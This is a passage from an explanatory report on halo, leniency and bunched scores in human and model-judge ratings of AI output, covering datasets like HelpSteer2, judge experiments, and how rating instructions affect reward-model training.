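The order of the lessons may matter too. Setnik and colleagues leave reflection on halo until the last stage, when raters already know the scale and can discuss their reasons with an expert. Pulakos's combined group had to learn both the standard and the warning in the time other groups had for one of them, and lost some of the benefit of learning the standard. In the experiment by Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, a programme that combined error training with other methods did better than its parts, so including a warning need not make training less effective. But neither experiment varied the order, so the idea that raters should learn the standard first remains a plausible guess.

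## Halo and bunched scores in ratings of AI output

AI developers collect ratings for some of the same reasons as employers. They pay people, or use another language model, to score a chatbot's answers on several dimensions. They use the scores to compare systems or to train a reward model, which learns to predict the scores and is then used to help train the chatbot. Errors in the ratings can therefore change how the chatbot behaves.

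Scores for AI answers often correlate strongly across dimensions, as employees' scores do. Some of this correlation is true halo, because good answers tend to be good in several ways, but experiments show that raters also introduce some of the correlation themselves.

### Correlated scores in training data

Two datasets from the chip company Nvidia show what such scores look like. For *HelpSteer* (2023), contractors scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, in which at least three people scored each of 21,362 answers from 0 to 4. The table shows how strongly each attribute correlates with helpfulness.

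| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | .85 | .94 |
| Coherence | .63 | .50 |
| Complexity | .24 | .18 |
| Verbosity | .26 | .06 |

Correctness correlates most closely with helpfulness in both datasets, as it should, because someone who asks when a pharmacy closes and gets the wrong time has received little help, however clear the answer. Nvidia collected the HelpSteer2 answers from models of several generations and sizes, while the original HelpSteer answers all came from one model. This probably added more true halo to HelpSteer2, since a stronger model will usually write answers that are both more correct and more helpful.

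Wang and colleagues think correctness became more important because almost every answer in HelpSteer2 was coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4. But the rating procedure changed too. One person scored each answer in HelpSteer, while for HelpSteer2 Nvidia kept the three ratings that agreed best and threw out about half the annotations. This removes noise, which raises correlations even if the raters' habits stay the same.

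The published figures suggest that raters' errors on helpfulness and correctness are related. In the final data, agreement between two raters is .79 for each attribute, on a statistic that works much like a correlation. By the standard conversion formula, the average of three such raters has a reliability of about .92. If the errors on the two attributes were unrelated, the averages could not correlate much above .92 even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing, yet the published correlation is .94. This is a rough calculation and the margin is small. Some of the shared error may also have a cause other than halo, since a rater who overlooks a wrong date will score both attributes too high.

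Correlations between criteria vary widely between two datasets of scores for AI output. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) analyses scores for 11,892 AI answers. Correctness correlates at only .17 with completeness, .11 with practicality and .10 with safety, while practicality and safety correlate at .63. Wrong repair advice is unlikely to be nearly as practical as right advice, so the correlations with correctness may be too low. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations of at least .45 between every pair of its five criteria, across 210 attempts by AI systems at consulting tasks. Neither dataset has reference scores, so the correlations alone cannot show how much of the halo is illusory.

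*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) found that scores for different qualities of a tutor overlapped, "either by definition or by perception or a combination of both". To find out whether perception is involved, researchers have to vary one quality and see whether the scores for another change.

### Experiments on human raters

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of language models' answers with hidden instructions to be either cautious or assertive. They asked crowdworkers to mark whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers also checked a sample of about 60 answers in each style to provide reference labels. The table leaves out answers where the model refused to help.

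| Style of answer | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found about twice as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while the crowdworkers reported less than a third as many. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased, and their samples are too small to establish that assertive answers contained more errors. But their labels don't suggest that assertive answers were more accurate, so the crowdworkers seem to have taken a confident tone as evidence of truth, which is illusory halo.

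Hosking and colleagues found more halo in a test meant to check that raters were paying attention. For some questions, they showed raters an answer that the same model had written to a different question. These answers were irrelevant but should have been no less factual than the model's other answers. Raters had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the question and to judge each kind of error separately. They still marked the misplaced answers as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions. Hosking and colleagues suspected that raters had formed a low opinion of the whole answer and then expected to find mistakes in it.

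Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality scores from people who had just checked the answers for specific errors with scores from people who had not. The errors almost always correlated more strongly with the first group's scores. In HelpSteer2, the same people scored every attribute of an answer, so this effect may account for some of the .94 correlation. When Hosking and colleagues had separate groups check for errors and score overall quality, factual errors lowered the overall scores much less than refusals to answer did.

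A change of tone does not always make ratings worse. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged how likely an AI's answers were to be correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 77.6 for people who saw generic messages from the AI and 56.1 for people who saw hedged ones. The second group made better decisions about when to accept the AI's answers, but found working with it less smooth. A hedge can carry information about the chance of an error, whereas the hidden instruction to be assertive contained no new information about the subject.

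*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a qualitative study, found that evaluators of chatbot answers confused correctness with depth and relevance with consistency, and considered answers more credible when they listed several references.

These experiments show that raters add some halo. But they don't show how much, because deliberately varied tone may affect ratings more or less than the tone of ordinary answers does. None of them separates the true and illusory parts of a correlation like HelpSteer2's.

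### Lenient and severe model judges

Developers increasingly use language models, called model judges, to score the output of AI systems. Several studies have compared these scores with those of human experts, which serve as a reference for measuring leniency.

In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five models judged their own and one another's assessments of how risky it would be to do business with particular merchants. Their scores averaged 0.46 points above the consensus of 26 payments-industry experts. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, scored their own work more than a point too high.

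*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found that four of five judges scored 302 AI answers more leniently than human experts did. Grok 4.3 was the least lenient of the four, averaging only 2.01 percentage points above the experts. But it was also the least accurate of the four, because it scored some answers far too high and others far too low. Its scores on individual answers differed from the experts' by an average of 13.03 points.

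Some researchers use a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity separately from the quality of the work. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), a study of human and model raters of summaries, gives the equation. For any two neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4, it is:

log odds of the higher score = quality of the work − severity of the rater − difficulty of the dimension − difficulty of that step on the scale

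If one rater is a unit more severe than another, the more severe rater's odds of giving the higher score are 37 percent of the other's. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to hate speech labels, says researchers should treat ratings that fit the model badly as information about the raters, the questions or the quality being measured.

The model can separate a severe rater from poor work only by comparing raters. If we add one unit to every rater's severity and one unit to the quality of every piece of work, all the odds stay the same. Detecting leniency that all the raters share therefore requires an external reference point.

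*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared model judges' scores with human scores. Twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese student essays three times. Because students wrote the essays, the results may not carry over fully to AI answers. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the judges' averages ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it, and 11 of the 12 were more severe than the human raters. On 1,400 English essays, the judges scored on average 12 to 31 percent of the scale lower than two trained raters, who differed from each other by only about 1 percent.

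The judges' severity was almost unrelated to how well they ranked the Portuguese essays. All twelve judges' scores correlated with the human scores at .47 to .56. Severity was also unstable. One new version of a model scored the same essays 133 points lower than the previous version.

So model judges can be lenient in one task and severe in another. Telling every judge to give lower scores might have improved the merchant ratings but would have made most of the essay ratings worse.

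### Bunched scores in model judges

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that several earlier studies found model judges avoiding the ends of the scale, mostly in tasks such as summaries and dialogue, and examines whether this also happens in clinical scoring. Some judges also favour a particular number. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found a preference for 4, which mostly persisted when the researchers reordered the scoring guide or relabelled the scores.

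Whether bunched scores are wrong depends on the work being rated. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports the distributions of people's and models' scores for the same news summaries. The table shows four of the fluency distributions, with averages and standard deviations calculated from them.

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
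| Humans | 0% | 2% | 8% | 2% | 88% | 4.76 | 0.68 |
| Gemini Pro | 0% | 16% | 77% | 7% | 0% | 2.91 | 0.47 |
| Mistral v3 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 59% | 37% | 4.33 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 | 10% | 30% | 17% | 34% | 9% | 3.02 | 1.18 |

By the usual error measures, Llama looks like the best rater, because its average is almost at the midpoint and its scores are the most spread out. The human raters look very lenient, but most of these summaries probably did read fluently. If we take the human scores as the reference, Llama's scores are off by at least 1.74 points on average, the gap between the two averages. Mistral's are off by less than one point on average, even if we pair its scores with the human ones in the worst possible way. Gemini Pro's scores are bunched in the wrong place, and spreading them evenly around 3 would not make them accurate.

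Sunkavalli found what looked like strong bunching in the judges' scores for the Portuguese essays. The judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern arises because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the human scored too low by mistake, so any other rater will tend to score them higher. Sunkavalli avoided this problem with the English essays by sorting them by one trained rater's scores and comparing the judges with the other rater. The judges' scores were then bunched on two of the four sets of essays, not on a third, and too spread out on the fourth. By Cronbach's rule, even real bunching may be sensible for judges whose scores correlate with the truth at only about .50.

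Some scoring habits are unrelated to the quality of the work. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reversed the numbering of a scoring guide but kept the descriptions of each level. They converted the new scores back to the old numbering and compared them with the original scores. If the judges had followed the descriptions, the two sets would have agreed as well as scores from two ordinary runs. Across 35 combinations of judge and task, agreement was never better than between ordinary runs, and the researchers concluded that no judge they tested was immune to the effect of the numbers. This effect resembles the response set that psychologists suspected in error-trained raters, in that the number itself influences the choice. The test measures consistency, so it does not show which numbering gives more accurate scores.

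### Halo in model judges

The clearest evidence of illusory halo in model judges comes from deliberately damaged texts. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), Hu, Gao and colleagues altered each of 1,000 texts in 18 ways, such as adding spelling mistakes or reversing a fact, and had GPT-3.5 score the texts before and after. Forty human annotators judged a sample to check which qualities each change should affect.

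In one example, a summary of a conversation said that other tablets were better than Apple's, and the altered version said that Apple was the best brand. Changes like this rightly lowered the scores GPT-3.5 gave for agreement with the source, by an average of 3.68 points. They also lowered its fluency scores by 2.80 points, although a false sentence can be fluent. Spelling mistakes lowered its coherence scores by 1.16 points. GPT-4, the more capable model, was better at detecting the changes but worse at keeping unrelated scores unchanged.

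Later studies found similar effects in other tasks:

- *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that judges gave similar scores on different dimensions even when the work was objectively weaker on some of them, mostly in creative writing.
- In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), telling a model that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business plan changed its score by 12 to 13 percentage points. Like the doctored folders in the 1975 workshop experiment, the endorsement said nothing about the plan itself.
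- *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change depending on which other criteria it scores at the same time.
- In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the criterion for an answer to a health question and left the answer alone. The verdict should have reversed too, but it did so in only 16.8 percent of cases for answers from one model and 32.2 percent for answers from another.

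The last result may mean that the judge scored the answer as a whole instead of on each criterion. The judge may also have misread the reversed criteria, which a small language model wrote and the researchers checked by hand.

Model judges do not always show more halo than people. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), people's scores for 200 pieces of AI-written feedback were correlated across several dimensions, while a model's scores for 2,000 pieces were nearly uncorrelated across most. Without reference scores, the model's low correlations could come from careful distinctions between dimensions or from noise.

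Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remained between a judge's scores after the Rasch model had accounted for the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of each dimension. When judges and people scored the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of two trained human raters. He regards the comparison as unresolved because the result depends heavily on the calculation. The human raters' halo was between .00 and .26 when he analysed them separately, and between .36 and .59 when he analysed them with the models. The measure also misses any mistaken impression that all the raters share, because the Rasch model counts it as part of the essay's quality.

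Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, came closer to separating true from illusory halo. They took texts that people had already scored on several dimensions and, among those with the same human score on one dimension, such as relevance, separated texts with similar scores on the other dimensions from texts with quite different ones. A judge that considers only relevance should be about equally accurate on both groups, while one influenced by other qualities should be less accurate on the texts with quite different scores.

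Li and Chaturvedi tested ten models in up to three ways of judging, on summaries, conversations and stories. Every judge did significantly worse on the uneven texts for at least some dimensions. The best judge overall, GPT-5.4 Mini, had an average correlation of .43 with the human scores, and its correlation on the two groups differed by an average of .15. As a check, they also tested FactScore, a method that splits a summary into separate claims and looks each one up in the source. Fluency should not easily influence such a method. Its gap was only .05 to .06, which was not statistically significant, compared with .12 to .22 for ordinary judges on the same task.

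But this gap does not show that ignoring the other dimensions would make the judges more accurate. In the earlier calculation, the most accurate rater also used the ratee's general level, and so misjudged the most uneven ratees. When Li and Chaturvedi removed remarks about other dimensions from three judges' written reasoning, the gap shrank by about .02, but the judges' overall correlation with the human scores changed by no more than .005.

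The human scores may also contain halo. Li and Chaturvedi found that human raters agreed with one another about equally well on the even and uneven texts, which suggests that the scores for the uneven texts were not simply noisier. But measuring agreement cannot reveal an illusory halo that all the raters share.

The same doubt affects a striking result in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of writing by language learners. It compared a human rater's scores with reference scores that averaged many ratings. The rater's single overall score followed the reference for each quality better than the rater's own score for that quality did:

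| Quality | Rater's score for that quality | Rater's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | .737 | .763 |
| Logicality | .723 | .762 |
| Willingness | .696 | .750 |

Language models showed much the same pattern. If the reference scores are right, the rater would have been more accurate giving each output its overall score on every criterion, which is the strongest possible halo. But the reference scores may contain the same halo as the rater's, in which case part of the agreement between the two is shared error.

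## What to tell people who rate AI output

Some AI developers have responded to bunched scores as employers did, by telling raters to spread them out. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) gave their annotators the rule "Use the Full Scale: Don't cluster ratings around the middle values". Like Bernardin and Pence's error training, this rule is about how the finished scores should look, not how to judge the work.

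Other guidelines push scores in one direction. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) includes the rule "If uncertain between two scores, assign the lower score", on a scale from 0 to 2. A rater who thinks 1 and 2 are equally likely to be correct will score half a point too low on average, or a quarter of the scale. The rule doesn't affect answers the rater is sure about, so it penalizes answers for being hard to judge.

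Instructions about halo are more ambiguous. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) has people compare pairs of AI answers on five criteria, with the instruction "Do evaluate each criterion independently". This could mean either looking for separate evidence on each criterion or making the judgments differ. The other *PRIMEAPE* instructions favour the first meaning, because raters are told to write two or three sentences of explanation for each criterion and to reject examples they don't feel confident judging.

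In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), raters score an AI's advice on one quality at a time, using narrow questions such as whether the advice answered what the user asked. But they first read the whole answer to get a general impression. They also have to justify scores of 0 or 3 in writing, but not the scores in between. Baker and Dismukes suspected that a similar rule discouraged airline instructors from giving extreme grades.

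### An experiment with model judges

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, measured how accurately language models marked with and without an instruction to use the full scale. Three models marked 146 psychology assignments from three British universities on a scale of 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their marks with those given by university staff. Each model used 27 different prompts. Nine gave no information about the expected marks. Nine gave the share of assignments that had received each class of degree mark. The last nine gave those shares and added a warning that language models tend to bunch their marks, followed by "Use the full range of the marking scale where the evidence warrants it".

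The table shows the typical error in marks, averaged over the nine prompts of each kind.

| Model | No information | Expected marks | Expected marks and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.17 | 10.77 | 10.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.17 | 9.56 | 10.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.16 | 9.03 | 9.07 |

Telling the models what marks to expect made Claude and Gemini significantly more accurate, but adding the instruction helped none of the three models. It made Claude significantly less accurate, by an average of 0.21 marks, and lowered the marks that Claude and GPT-5.4 gave, which were already too low on average.

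This is good but limited evidence that a reminder to use the scale does not make up for a lack of information. The researchers never tried the instruction without the expected marks. They also calculated the expected marks from the same set of assignments, which probably made them more useful than they would be in practice. GPT-5.4's best prompt did include the instruction. Its error was 8.76, against 9.08 for the same prompt without the instruction, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

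Corsi and colleagues also tried correcting the marks afterwards, on 608 other assignments. Adding 3.9 to each of Claude's marks reduced its average error from 7.39 to 6.71. Also stretching the marks to match the spread of the human marks raised the error to 7.58. Neither adjustment changed the order of the assignments. Quadratic weighted kappa, an agreement statistic that tends to be higher when a judge's marks are spread like the human ones, rose from .39 to .46 and then to .49. A university that looked only at kappa would have chosen the least accurate of the three sets.

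Stretching Claude's marks did harm because, by Cronbach's rule, they were already too spread out. At Nottingham, they varied 83 percent as much as the human marks, but their rank correlation with the human marks was only .46, so they should have varied about half as much.

Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment with people who rate AI output, so what follows about them is an inference from the workplace studies and the calculations earlier in this report.

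### The case for wider scores

The strongest argument for asking raters to use the whole scale is that tied scores waste data. Many developers train a chatbot on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, so they can't use tied pairs. When Wang and colleagues turned the HelpSteer2 scores into such pairs, they discarded the roughly 29 percent with equal helpfulness scores, leaving 7,221 of about 10,150 training pairs.

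In many of these ties, the annotators did prefer one answer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators compare the two answers directly as well as score them. When the helpfulness scores were equal, the annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 percent of cases. Either the five-point scale was too coarse to show the differences they saw, or they hadn't bothered to record them.

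Model judges can also use too little of a rating scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, judges from the Qwen family gave most solutions nearly 10 out of 10, which makes the solutions almost impossible to rank. Judges from another family used much more of the scale.

Bunched scores do not always hide useful distinctions. A judge in *Elo-Evolve* (2026) gave the middle score to 41.9 percent of answers and divided its other scores fairly evenly among 1, 2, 4 and 5, for a standard deviation of about 1.2. When experts rated an answer one point higher, the judge's score rose by only 0.028, and the experts' ratings explained only 0.3 percent of the variance in its scores. Because the judge's scores varied for reasons almost unrelated to quality, spreading them further would have added no information.

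Stretching scores is more useful when a program has measured the differences exactly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes automatic checks that can give more than 0.9 out of 1 both to an answer with one mistake and to an answer with ten. The researchers rescale such scores within each group of answers so that the chatbot gets a clearer signal. They warn that rescaling alone could give full credit to answers in a group where every answer fails.

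### Five answers, four of them good

Suppose a rater scores five answers to the same question from 1 to 5. Four are good and nearly equal, and one is poor. The table shows the scores the rater would give with no instruction about the scale, and two sets of scores the rater might give if told to use the whole scale. In the "stretched" column, the rater sees the small differences between the good answers correctly but exaggerates them. In the "invented" column, the rater cannot see those differences and makes some up.

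| Answer | True quality | No instruction | Stretched | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 4.2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 4.1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4.0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 2.0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average distance from true quality** | 0 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | 10 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| **Tied pairs** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Pairs in the wrong order** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

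Stretching and inventing move the scores about equally far from the truth, but stretching resolves all six ties correctly, while inventing gets three wrong, as tossing coins would on average.

How much harm this does depends on what the developer trains on:

| Training data | Stretched scores | Invented scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Wrong targets | Wrong targets and wrong order |
| Score differences | Wrong weights | Wrong weights and wrong order |
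| Pairwise choices | No harm, and fewer ties | Wrong order |

A reward model trained to predict scores will learn to give D a 2, the score that E deserves. If an uninstructed rater gave a 3 to a mediocre answer to another question, the model may then rank that answer above D.

Training on score differences also uses how much better one answer is than another. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, and their best used the formula:

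loss = −m × log σ(reward of better answer − reward of worse answer)

Here σ converts the difference between two rewards into a probability between 0 and 1, and m is the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. A larger m makes a pair count for more in training. If a developer took m from the stretched scores, the pair A and D would count three times as much as the pair D and E, even though the true gap is 0.3 for A and D and 2.0 for D and E.

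Accurate information about preference strength is useful. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, accuracy was 92.7 percent with this formula and 91.5 percent with one that ignored strength. This is a small gain on one benchmark, and inaccurate strength labels can eliminate it. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that after researchers shuffled half of the strength labels, a reward model trained on them did worse than one trained without strength labels. Comparing fewer answers at a time made the method less sensitive to the shuffled labels.

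Pairwise choices are safest from stretching because only the order matters. Their accuracy depends on how often raters are right when they see a small difference. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates careful and careless raters by setting the chance of a correct choice to σ(β × difference in quality), where a larger β means a more careful rater. With β at 1, a rater has an 88 percent chance of choosing correctly when the difference is 2 points and a 52 percent chance when it is 0.1.

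The formula is an assumption, but the limited data on real raters is consistent with it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They chose the same answer in 74 percent of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of 29 cases (59 percent) where they had called it slightly better. Choosing at random would give 50 percent. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a much smaller effect in a larger dataset, HelpSteer3, where another annotator was 3.65 percentage points more likely to agree with strong preferences than with weak ones.

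Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy did not suffer until a large share of the pairs were randomly reversed. But raters who have to invent a difference may fall back on something systematic, such as the length of an answer or its place on the page, and a reward model can learn that.

In the comparisons that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6 percent of pairs and the first in 36.5 percent. The gap was relatively larger among slight preferences, at 18.5 percent against 14.8 percent. The researchers suspected that the later answer had made a stronger impression, but they could not rule out that the second answers were better.

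The researchers had also given annotators no way to call two answers equally good, so that they would have to choose. This resembles telling raters to spread their scores, but the researchers had a safeguard. Three to five people usually judged each pair, and the researchers dropped the 22 percent of pairs where the annotators' preferences averaged out to about zero. People who invent preferences independently will often disagree, so averaging exposes many invented preferences. A team with one rater per answer cannot make this check.

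### Linked qualities scored as if they were separate

Telling raters to score every criterion independently can cause a different error. Wang and colleagues combined the predicted HelpSteer2 scores into a single number for choosing which answers to train on:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Suppose one answer gives the wrong closing time for a pharmacy in clear prose. It deserves a 1 for helpfulness, a 1 for correctness and a 4 for coherence, which gives a goodness of 3.25. A partly right but clumsy answer deserves 2, 2 and 3, which gives a goodness of 4.25. If the rater thinks the scores for helpfulness and correctness should differ more and raises the wrong answer's helpfulness to 3, that answer's goodness rises to 4.55, and the chatbot learns to prefer it.

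The same thing can happen gradually across a whole dataset. Suppose true helpfulness falls by 0.9 points for each point of correctness lost. If raters make up half of the helpfulness scores to keep the two criteria apart, the average drop in scored helpfulness will be only 0.45 points. A reward model trained on these scores learns that mistakes harm helpfulness half as much as they really do. The correctness score limits the damage because it still penalizes mistakes directly. In the goodness formula, the total penalty for a lost point of correctness falls from 1.39 to 1.09, or 21 percent.

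Independent scoring is right for qualities that are unrelated. Wang and colleagues were pleased that verbosity hardly correlated with helpfulness in HelpSteer2, because a reward model could then learn that longer answers are not better. If the raters had let a good impression raise every score, the model might have learned that longer answers are better.

Guideline writers could ask raters to base each score on separate evidence, without requiring the scores to differ. Raters would check the facts before scoring correctness and consider what the user needed before scoring helpfulness. The guidelines could also include a note that an answer whose main fact is wrong will usually score low on both.

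### Other ways to record small differences

Developers can describe what each score means and give examples. The HelpSteer2 guidelines describe all five levels of each quality and include scored answers. In one example, a user asks a yes-or-no question. The one-word answer "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while a full sentence that says the same thing gets a 3 for helpfulness. In another, an answer that blames eczema on a tainted soul gets a 0 for correctness, a 1 for helpfulness and a 3 for coherence. Raters can see from these examples that an answer's scores should sometimes be similar and sometimes differ.

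This approach assumes that the example scores are correct, and it does not always stop scores from bunching. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, scored examples cut a model's average error by 17 percent, but the model still avoided the ends of the scale. Descriptions without examples may do less. In Corsi and colleagues' experiment, a university's full marking guide did not help any model and increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks.

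Raters can also compare answers directly. In the *Cheems* project (2025), which built Chinese reward models, annotators scored the answers, compared those with identical scores, and then checked the ranking against the scores. This let them record a preference between tied answers without distorting the scores. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study of writing assessment in which both people and models were more reliable when comparing texts than when scoring them against criteria.

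Raters should be allowed to rate two answers as tied. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) extends the usual training method to include ties and reports better results, but the researchers had no human-annotated dataset with ties to test it on. Comparisons also don't show how good an answer is, since the better of two may still be bad. Wang and colleagues point out that rewards from a model trained only on comparisons can't be compared across questions, so an answer that gets a 4 need not be better than an answer to a different question that gets a 2.

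Another option is to let people use the scale as they like and adjust their scores afterwards. *QoNext* (2025) subtracted each rater's average from their scores and divided the results by their standard deviation. This removes differences in leniency and spread, but it assumes that everyone rated equally good and varied work. Suppose one rater sees five strong answers and gives 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4, while another sees five weak ones and gives 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. After the adjustment, the 4 becomes −2 and the 2 becomes +2. The assumption is more reasonable for *QoNext*, where each rater scored 54 randomly chosen answers per session.

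*ReasonEdit* (2026) replaces each score with its rank among the same rater's scores, because whole numbers from 1 to 5 do not follow a normal distribution. This method depends on the same assumption about who rated what.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used a more cautious method on ratings by 1,394 people who had scored AI answers from 0 to 100. He fitted a line for each person that converts a reward model's prediction into that person's score, then pulled each line towards the average person's. The pull was stronger for people with less data, as in Kelley's formula. The typical prediction error was 25.5 with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each person, and 23.3 with the pull. The share of pairs in the right order stayed at 68 percent, because changing someone's average and spread does not change the order of their scores. For the same reason, no such adjustment can repair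 differences that a rater invented.

A finer scale lets raters record smaller differences, but it does not help them notice those differences. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people and models scored the same work on three scales, and they agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a judge scoring from 0 to 100 used more than 90 different values. Preferred answers scored 16 to 19 points higher on average than rejected ones, but 19 to 28 percent of the scores for rejected answers were still 80 or more. The paper therefore used these scores only to break ties between answers that did equally well on strict rules.

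The range of the scale can also change a model's scores. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) found that judges' scores were lower on narrow and shifted ranges, even after conversion to a scale from 0 to 100.

With a model judge, developers can get finer scores without any instruction. A judge assigns a probability to each possible score, and *TrustJudge* (2025) proposes using the average weighted by these probabilities instead of the likeliest score. If a judge gives two answers the same 60 percent chance of a 4, but gives the first a 40 percent chance of a 5 and the second a 40 percent chance of a 3, both would normally get a 4, while their weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6. This helps only if the probabilities reflect real differences in quality.

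### A test a team can run

A team can test in a few days whether telling its raters to "use the whole scale" helps. It would randomly assign raters to two groups and give both the same examples, practice and guidelines, except that one group's guidelines would include that sentence. Giving both groups equal practice avoids a problem in some workplace experiments, where raters trained to avoid rating errors had also had more practice than the comparison group.

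The raters need answers whose correct scores are already known. The team could plant a known number of mistakes in good answers, or ask experts to score the answers with enough time to check every fact and no instruction about how widely to spread their scores. Averaging ordinary raters' scores wouldn't work, because the average keeps any bias they share. Forty answers, five to each of eight questions, would be enough to include some questions where four answers are nearly equal in quality and others where all five differ. Some answers should be equally good on every criterion and others better on some criteria than on others, since the advice may help with one kind and hurt with the other.

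The team should compare the groups on their average distance from the reference scores and on the share of pairs they put in the right order, counting a tie as half right. On the second measure, the uninstructed rater in the example above and the rater who invents differences both score 7 out of 10. The spread of scores is useful only for checking that raters followed the instruction.

Within each group of Pulakos's students, average distance from the true scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. If its raters vary as much, the team needs about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points. Having everyone score half of the answers before seeing their group's guidelines would reduce that number, to about 40 per group if raters' errors before and after correlate at .60. Eighty people scoring 40 answers each, at three minutes per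 answer, would need 160 hours in total.

Suppose the instruction raises the standard deviation of the scores from 0.8 to 1.2 and their average distance from the reference scores from 0.60 to 0.72, while raters with and without it both order 70 percent of pairs correctly. The raters followed the instruction, but their scores became less accurate and their ordering did not improve, so the team should drop it. If the share of correct pairs had risen to 78 percent instead, the team could keep the instruction for collecting pairwise choices, but not for collecting scores that a model will be trained to predict.

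Testing a model judge takes less work, because the same judge can score every answer with and without the instruction. Corsi and colleagues' results suggest that about 90 items would be enough to detect the loss they found for Claude, and about 370 to detect Gemini's, whose marks changed less consistently. A team that tests only one prompt will need more items, because Corsi and colleagues averaged over nine prompts. The team should also repeat the test whenever it changes the judge or the kind of work, because the best prompt in the experiment differed by model and by university.
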